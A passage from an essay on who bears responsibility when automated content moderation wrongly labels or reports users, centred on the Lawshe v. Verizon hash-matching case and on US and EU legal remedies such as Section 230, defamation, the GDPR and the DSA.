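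Giving up such machines would close the gap, but Matthias thinks most people would refuse, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

The argument seems to fit harm labels well. No engineer at Google decided, or could have predicted, that a classifier would flag a father's photograph of his sick son.

Matthias's closest example to moderation is software that looks for lung cancer in biopsies where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias thinks blaming them for a false alarm would be unjust because they did the best they could.

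But those designers made a choice, knowing that more patients would get false alarms, though not which ones. Whoever sets a moderation threshold is in the same position. In the earlier example of a million posts, a false-positive rate of 1% instead of 0.1% adds about 9,000 wrong flags. A manager who approves the looser setting can't foresee any particular mistake, so the third premise is true of each one. But it isn't true of the error rate, because the manager can foresee roughly how many mistakes there will be and decide whether anyone will be free to correct them.

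Matthias anticipates this reply. He says that a statistic, such as the share of lifts that run close to their best performance, can't rule out errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible for one. That is a good reason not to accuse the manager of singling out a particular user, but it doesn't excuse the manager for the risk. An airline that skips inspections is responsible for the danger even though it can't know which aircraft will fail.

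The fourth premise is weaker for platforms than for remote clinics. The clinic in the example has no pathologist available, but a platform without enough reviewers has usually decided how many to employ, as Meta did when it cut its teams in 2026. Other identifiable people decide which hashes go on a list and what penalty follows a match. The second premise doesn't apply to hash matching, because it involves no learning.

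The Irish Times (2023) reports that Matthias himself now thinks closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that AI systems of this kind can't bear any responsibility, so all of it falls on people. Designers answer for the system's structure, deployers for where and under what pressures people use it, and operators for checking its output. This division is sensible, but the argument for it is incomplete. Matthias worried that neither the machine nor any person could fairly bear responsibility, and ruling out the machine doesn't establish that a person can fairly bear it. The better reply to him is that people made particular choices about thresholds, lists and staff.

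Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the real difficulty is having too many responsible people. His starting example is a lorry driver who kills a child through pure bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be disrespectful to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. In Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against it. They may only need to explain that they took care and failed. Several people can each be fully answerable, because one person's contribution doesn't reduce another's responsibility.

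Under this view, the engineer, the policy manager and the reviewer all owe a wrongly banned user an answer. In practice, each can refer the user to the others, as The BMJ found when the fact-checkers said Facebook controlled the wording of the warning. A company could prevent this by naming one person who must get the answers and give them to the user.

Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. This has some appeal for moderation, because a reviewer who must choose between leaving a possible threat online and ruining a possibly innocent person may feel guilty either way. Letting software decide could spare the reviewer that guilt. However, the argument gives no reason to excuse the company, which wrote the rule and chose the software calmly and in advance.

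### How the last person in the chain absorbs the blame

A reviewer is often the easiest person to blame, because there is a record of who pressed the button. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

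One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. This misled them into thinking there was too much water, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that other people had designed the control room, and that managers had let a problem with clogged filters continue for weeks.

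A moderator can be in much the same position. One of Meta's reviewers wrongly removed an awareness-raising post after seeing only its third image, but someone else had designed the screen that hid the rest. The OpenAI staff who decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge user were applying the company's threshold for calling the police. A reviewer with a minute per case and a quota deserves little blame for missing what a ten-minute review would have found, but one who had the time and the documents and still approved everything unread deserves much more.

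Companies can also blame the software. Meta blamed errors in its systems when Brazilian and American campaigners complained about restrictions in autumn 2026. Both "human error" and "technical error" leave out the managers who chose the system and decided how many people would check it.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it hadn't delivered the dose. The press learned of this only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A log of what each reviewer could see, and for how long, would help investigators be as fair to moderators.

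### Lawshe's two images

*Lawshe v. Verizon* shows how hard it is to assign responsibility even when no machine learning is involved. William Lawshe, an officer of Florida's wildlife commission (News4JAX, 2023), kept pornography in his Verizon cloud storage, which a contractor called Synchronoss ran. He says the material was legal and showed consenting adults.

Most of what follows comes from Lawshe's complaint, as summarised by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc. et al*. The judge had to assume at that stage that his allegations were true, and no trial tested them.

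Synchronoss compared customers' files with lists of hashes, some of them tagged by NCMEC. The tag "apparent" meant an image clearly showed a child, and "unconfirmed" meant the person's age was hard to determine. Synchronoss reported one of Lawshe's images in October 2022 after a match tagged "apparent", and another in January 2023 after a match tagged "unconfirmed". Lawshe says anyone who glanced at either image would have seen adults.

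The second report stated that Synchronoss had viewed the whole image, that the image wasn't publicly available and that it showed a "pre-pubescent" minor. Lawshe alleges that all three statements were false. He says the reports went out instantly without human review, and the image carried the watermark of a public website.

NCMEC forwarded both reports. After the second, investigators used a subpoena to search almost all of Lawshe's digital information, and the sheriff's office arrested him in April 2023. He resigned before the commission could fire him. Prosecutors dropped all three charges on 27 December. First Coast News' *Former FWC officer has all charges dropped after 2023 child porn arrest* reports that, according to Lawshe, the website checks its models' ages and had verified that this one was over 18.

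### What the court decided, and why the decision disappeared

Lawshe sued Verizon and Synchronoss for defamation and for disclosing his private files. The companies relied on 18 U.S.C. § 2258B, which bars civil claims and criminal charges that arise from a provider's duty to report child abuse material. The immunity covers a provider's directors and employees too. It doesn't apply to intentional misconduct or *actual malice*, which in defamation law means making a statement knowing it is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is true.

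On 28 February 2025 the court dismissed the claims about the first report and let those about the second continue. It reasoned that the immunity covers a report to NCMEC only if the law requires it. Immunity therefore depended on whether each match had given the companies actual knowledge of an "apparent violation".

A match tagged "apparent" met that test, so the companies were immune for the first report even though it was wrong. The court thought that requiring a person to check the image first would practically force companies to view illegal images to detect them.

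The "unconfirmed" tag meant only that someone at NCMEC couldn't tell whether the image was illegal. The court held that this indicated a possible violation rather than an apparent one, so the second report was voluntary and the immunity didn't cover it. For the same reason, the companies couldn't use the exception for NCMEC reports in the Stored Communications Act, the federal law that generally stops online services from disclosing customers' files.

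The court's second ground didn't depend on the tag. If Synchronoss claimed to have viewed an image that nobody had opened, it may have recklessly ignored whether its report was true. That would be actual malice, and the companies would lose their immunity even for a report they were required to make.

The first ground depended on the assumption that the companies could see NCMEC's tags. Perkins Coie's *Can Providers Be Sued for Mistaken CSAM Reports?*, by a US law firm, explains that Verizon asked the court to reconsider because NCMEC didn't tell it which images were "unconfirmed". If that is right, Verizon couldn't have treated the two matches differently. The second ground would still hold, because a company knows whether its own staff have opened a file.

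Lawshe also argued that the first report was malicious. He compared the companies to someone who knows that one parcel in ten contains a bomb and mails all ten. The court rejected the comparison because he gave no facts about how often the companies' reports were wrong. A user can hardly supply that figure if the companies don't publish it. This creates a bad incentive, because a company that never measures its error rate has a legal advantage over one that publishes it.

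Lawshe also argued that a company can't have "actual knowledge" through software alone, because no human then has that knowledge. The court left the question open because he hadn't developed the argument enough.

According to Pfefferkorn, the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had settled. They then jointly asked it to vacate the 2025 order, which it did on 2 February. The order no longer has legal force, but another user could still rely on the statute's exception for actual malice. No court decided whether anyone at Synchronoss had looked at the picture.

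### Who should answer to Lawshe

If Lawshe's account is right, several parties contributed to his arrest. Each controlled a different decision, and most have some legal protection of their own.

| Party | What it controlled | What it should answer for | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | The tags, and who could see them | Explaining why its staff listed images of adults | Its own immunity under federal law, with exceptions |
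| Synchronoss | Whether anyone looked, and the wording of the reports | Blame and payment for any claim of a review that never happened | Immunity for reporting, except for misconduct such as actual malice |
| Verizon | The choice of contractor and the terms of its work | Explaining the reports to its customer, and a share of any payment | The same |
| The medical expert who assessed the model's age | An opinion that the model was under 18 | Explaining the method, and blame if it was unsuitable | Depends on state law |
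| The sheriff's office | The search, the arrest and any checks beforehand | Blame and payment if it ignored clear signs that the model was an adult | Officers are personally immune unless they broke clearly established law |

The expert belonged to a child protection team at the University of Florida. First Coast News reports that the expert used the Tanner scale, which describes the stages of puberty, and that Lawshe's lawyers say it can't reliably establish anyone's age. Pfefferkorn asks how a review by Synchronoss would have helped if the police still arrested Lawshe after people had looked at the image. One possible answer is that the claim of an earlier review influenced the expert. An expert may find it easier to see a child in a picture if a company has apparently looked at it and described a "pre-pubescent" minor.

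The police also had reason to doubt the tip. Action News Jax's *Former Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commissioner suing St. Johns County Sheriff's Office* reports that case documents showed the tip concerned an "unconfirmed" image. An investigator who traced the watermark could have asked the website about the model's age before the arrest. The sheriff's office should therefore answer for the arrest, and Synchronoss for any false statements it made, even if the other was also at fault.

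The many separate protections create a practical gap in accountability that doesn't depend on Matthias's argument. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that large organisations had this "problem of many hands" long before machine learning. Each party can name someone else who might have prevented the harm, and the injured person has to sue each of them under different rules.

### Should companies be immune for wrong reports?

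Pfefferkorn welcomed the end of the 2025 order. Without broad immunity, she argues, a user can sue a provider for reporting and the government can fine it for failing to report. Borderline images are common at the scale providers work, and some mistakes are inevitable, so the law should protect providers that have to decide what to report.

She also thinks the court's distinction between "mistaken" reports, which keep immunity, and "unfounded" ones, which lose it, would be unworkable. Plaintiffs' lawyers would describe every mistake as unfounded. Even a provider that won might first have to spend heavily on producing documents and witnesses, and courts couldn't examine reports individually when there are tens of millions a year. Providers also wouldn't know which of NCMEC's other tags they could safely rely on. In courts that distrust automated matches, providers might have to review even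 the matches tagged "apparent".

One argument against broad immunity is that, as Pfefferkorn acknowledges, a false report has almost no consequences for the company, but the user can lose their job, family and privacy. Amazon's over-reporting suggests that companies don't limit such reports on their own.

Opponents of this immunity can add that removing it seems unlikely to lead to many lawsuits. Pfefferkorn found only two earlier cases about it, from 2013 and 2020, and both failed. But the immunity may have discouraged others from suing, so the small number is weak evidence of what would happen without it.

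Both sides have a point, as the earlier example shows. A mistaken report cost the company $1 and a missed one $999, so it reported any file with more than a 0.1% chance of being abuse material. If lawsuits added an average of $10 to the cost of each mistaken report, the cut-off would rise to about 1.1%. If they added $100, it would rise to about 9.2%. The company would send fewer mistaken reports, but it would also miss more real abuse. With the 9.2% cut-off, for instance, it would report no files with a 5% chance, even though one in 20 of them would show real abuse.

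A narrower rule would avoid most of this trade-off. Companies could keep their immunity for honest mistakes, including automated ones, but lose it when they falsely claim that a person viewed the file. They could avoid that liability by stating that nobody had viewed it, so they would have no reason to report fewer files. The vacated order's second ground came close to this rule. Congress could remove doubt by writing the rule into law.

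That would still leave people like Lawshe without compensation when everyone had made an honest mistake. Matthias observes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A compensation fund could likewise pay people whom the police had cleared, without making them prove who was to blame. If providers had paid ten cents for each of the 21.3 million CyberTips in 2025, the fund would have raised about $2.1 million, enough for 42 payments of $50,000. But a levy on reports penalises companies for scanning, so general taxation might be a better source. A payment also can't fully restore a reputation. A legal expert for Action News Jax said many people would go on believing Lawshe was guilty.

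### Suing over a ban or a label in the United States

Most wrongly labelled users lose their account but are never arrested. In the United States, they are very unlikely to get it back through a court. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, bars treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Courts generally regard removing posts or closing an account as a publisher's decision, so they dismiss most claims about it. Another part of the law protects good-faith removal of material that the service considers objectionable. The First Amendment also gives platforms some freedom to choose what they carry.

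Courts sometimes allow a claim that the platform broke a specific promise to proceed, but platforms usually promise little in their terms of service and reserve the right to close accounts at their discretion. A user who paid for a subscription might recover the fee.

Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own words, so a label can in principle be defamatory. The plaintiff generally has to show that the label was a false statement of fact, that it harmed their reputation, that the company was at fault, and that the label reached someone other than the plaintiff. A report to NCMEC or a public warning on a post can meet the last requirement, but a notice of "child sexual exploitation" that only the account's owner sees does not.

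Whether a label counts as a statement of fact depends on its wording and where it appears. The television journalist John Stossel sued Meta and its fact-checkers after Facebook labelled one of his videos about climate change "missing context" and another "partly false". A federal judge in California dismissed the case, *Stossel v. Meta*, in 2022. Legal Newsline quotes her as saying that calling a process a "fact-check" doesn't make the assessment "an actionable statement of objective fact".

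Goldman (2022), in *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations*, explains that the judge saw the labels as the reviewers' subjective interpretations. One label also linked to an article disclosing the facts behind it, which helped the defendants. Platforms therefore have a good legal reason to explain their labels, since readers who can see the evidence can form their own view. In *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), the US District Court for the Northern District of California also granted the defendants' motions under California's anti-SLAPP law, which protects speech on public issues from weak lawsuits. A plaintiff who loses such a motion normally has to pay the defendant's legal fees, which is a serious risk for an ordinary user.

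Malwarebytes, a security software company, flagged a competitor's programs as "malicious" and as a "threat". In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that in that setting both words were claims of fact that evidence could prove or disprove. It treated another label, "potentially unwanted program", as opinion. The case concerned false advertising between competitors, so a banned user couldn't bring the same claim, but the distinction between fact and opinion is also central to defamation law. In an earlier ruling in the same case, the court held that Section 230 doesn't protect a company that blocks a rival's software to harm competition.

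By this reasoning, "hateful" or "misleading" will often count as an opinion, especially if the platform shows the post and explains its reasons. "Child sexual abuse material" is much closer to "malicious", because a birth certificate can prove it false. "Credible threat" falls somewhere between them. The labels that do the most damage are therefore the most likely to count as facts, but platforms usually send them only to NCMEC or the police, and immunity is strongest for those reports.

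Lawshe's other claim, under the Stored Communications Act, has an advantage because Section 230 expressly exempts communications privacy law. A user who proves an actual loss can recover at least $1,000 and legal fees. But the claim succeeds only if the service unlawfully disclosed private files, and a company that relied in good faith on a legal authorisation has a complete defence.

### Compensation and fines in the EU

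European users have more rights to invoke. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of data protection law, although the sums are often small. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a person must show some damage beyond the breach itself, but that the damage doesn't have to be serious.

Article 82 also addresses the problem of many hands. If several companies took part in the same unlawful processing and each bears some responsibility, the user can claim the full amount from any one of them. That company can then recover the others' shares. This fits Kiener's view that several people can each be fully responsible. If a European user had suffered as Lawshe did and both companies had broken the GDPR, the user could have sued the cloud provider alone and left it to recover the contractor's share.

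Awards vary widely. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be enough compensation for losing control of personal data in a Facebook leak. The court in Ghent that ruled against Meta's shadow ban awarded the user, a politician, about €27,000. Someone who earns a living through an account can show lost income, while a person who lost only family photographs has to put a value on distress.

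Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for loss caused by a platform's breach of that law, such as a failure to give reasons or to run a proper appeal. National courts decide the amount. The user must show that the breach caused the loss, which can be hard. For example, if a platform was right to close an account but explained the decision badly, the poor explanation may not have caused any loss.

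Regulators can impose much larger sums. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, for the most serious GDPR breaches, and 6% of turnover under the DSA. None of this money goes to users, so the drivers whose accounts Uber suspended get nothing from its fine of nearly €825 million. Regulators also choose which breaches to pursue. The European Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for its verification badges, advertising records and access for researchers rather than wrongful bans.

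The table sets out what a wrongly banned user can obtain by each route.

| Route | What the user can obtain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| US lawsuit over the ban | Usually nothing; occasionally money for a broken promise | Section 230 and the terms of service |
| US defamation claim | Damages for harm to reputation | The label must be a false claim of fact that reached someone else |
| US Stored Communications Act | Actual losses, with a $1,000 minimum, and legal fees | Covers only unlawful disclosure of private files |
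| GDPR | Personal data, human review of some automated decisions, compensation | Proving the breach and the damage |
| DSA | Reasons, an appeal, an outside opinion, compensation | The outside body's decision isn't binding, and the user must prove loss |
| Regulator's fine | No money, but perhaps a better system | The regulator decides whether to act |

For many users, getting the account back matters more than compensation, and an appeal is much cheaper than a lawsuit. Danny Mekić won two cases against X but received only $1.87 for the restriction itself. The main value of a court case may be the information it forces a company to produce, which other users can then cite.

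### False reports, hijacked accounts and invented reviews

Some wrong labels result from deliberate misuse of the system. In a coordinated campaign of false reports, a group agrees to accuse the same person of breaking the rules, hoping that software or a hurried reviewer will act. The people who knowingly lie deserve most of the blame. The target can sue them for defamation, because Section 230 doesn't protect people from liability for their own content. But they are often hard to find, since they may use false names or live abroad.

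The platform should answer for giving weight to the number of reports. Suppose one honest report doubles the odds that a post breaks a rule. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 1,024, but ten people who agreed to send the same complaint provide no more evidence than one of them. A platform that treats the two cases alike gives groups a way to harass people, even if it didn't intend to. It could reduce this risk by using reports only to decide what to review first.

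The law treats false reporters unevenly. Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to warn people who often submit obviously unfounded notices, then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. US copyright law lets a user sue someone who knowingly makes a false infringement claim, though these suits rarely succeed. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law on intimate images shared without consent, requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request but has no similar penalty for false requests. Victims benefit from fast removal, and a penalty limited to deliberate lies wouldn't slow it down.

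When an intruder takes over an account and posts banned material, the intruder is to blame for both the hacking and the posts. The owner should not have to answer for the posts, even if a careless password made the intrusion easier. The platform should answer for its own security and for what it does after the owner complains. It holds the login records that could show a new device or location, and the owner usually can't see them once the account is closed, so it makes sense for the platform to check them before making a ban permanent. If the platform's own tools let the intruder in, as when hackers exploited Meta's support chatbot in May 2026, it should also pay for the resulting losses.

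A false claim of review differs from the other two because it comes from the company. It may be a deliberate lie, or the result of a form that fills in "viewed" automatically. The automatic entry is less blameworthy, but somebody designed the form and somebody should have tested it. The company that sends the report should answer for the claim to the police and to the person named in the report. If it hired a contractor, it can recover the cost under their contract.

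Users can be deceived in the same way on appeal, when a message says that "our team" has reviewed a case that only software examined. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and many state laws let consumers sue. In the EU, Article 20 of the DSA bars platforms from deciding such appeals by software alone, so a false claim of review could conceal a second breach. Regulators could check these claims by asking for the log entry that shows who opened the file, when and for how long. Platforms could also use that log to fill in the statement about human review automatically in their reports to the police.
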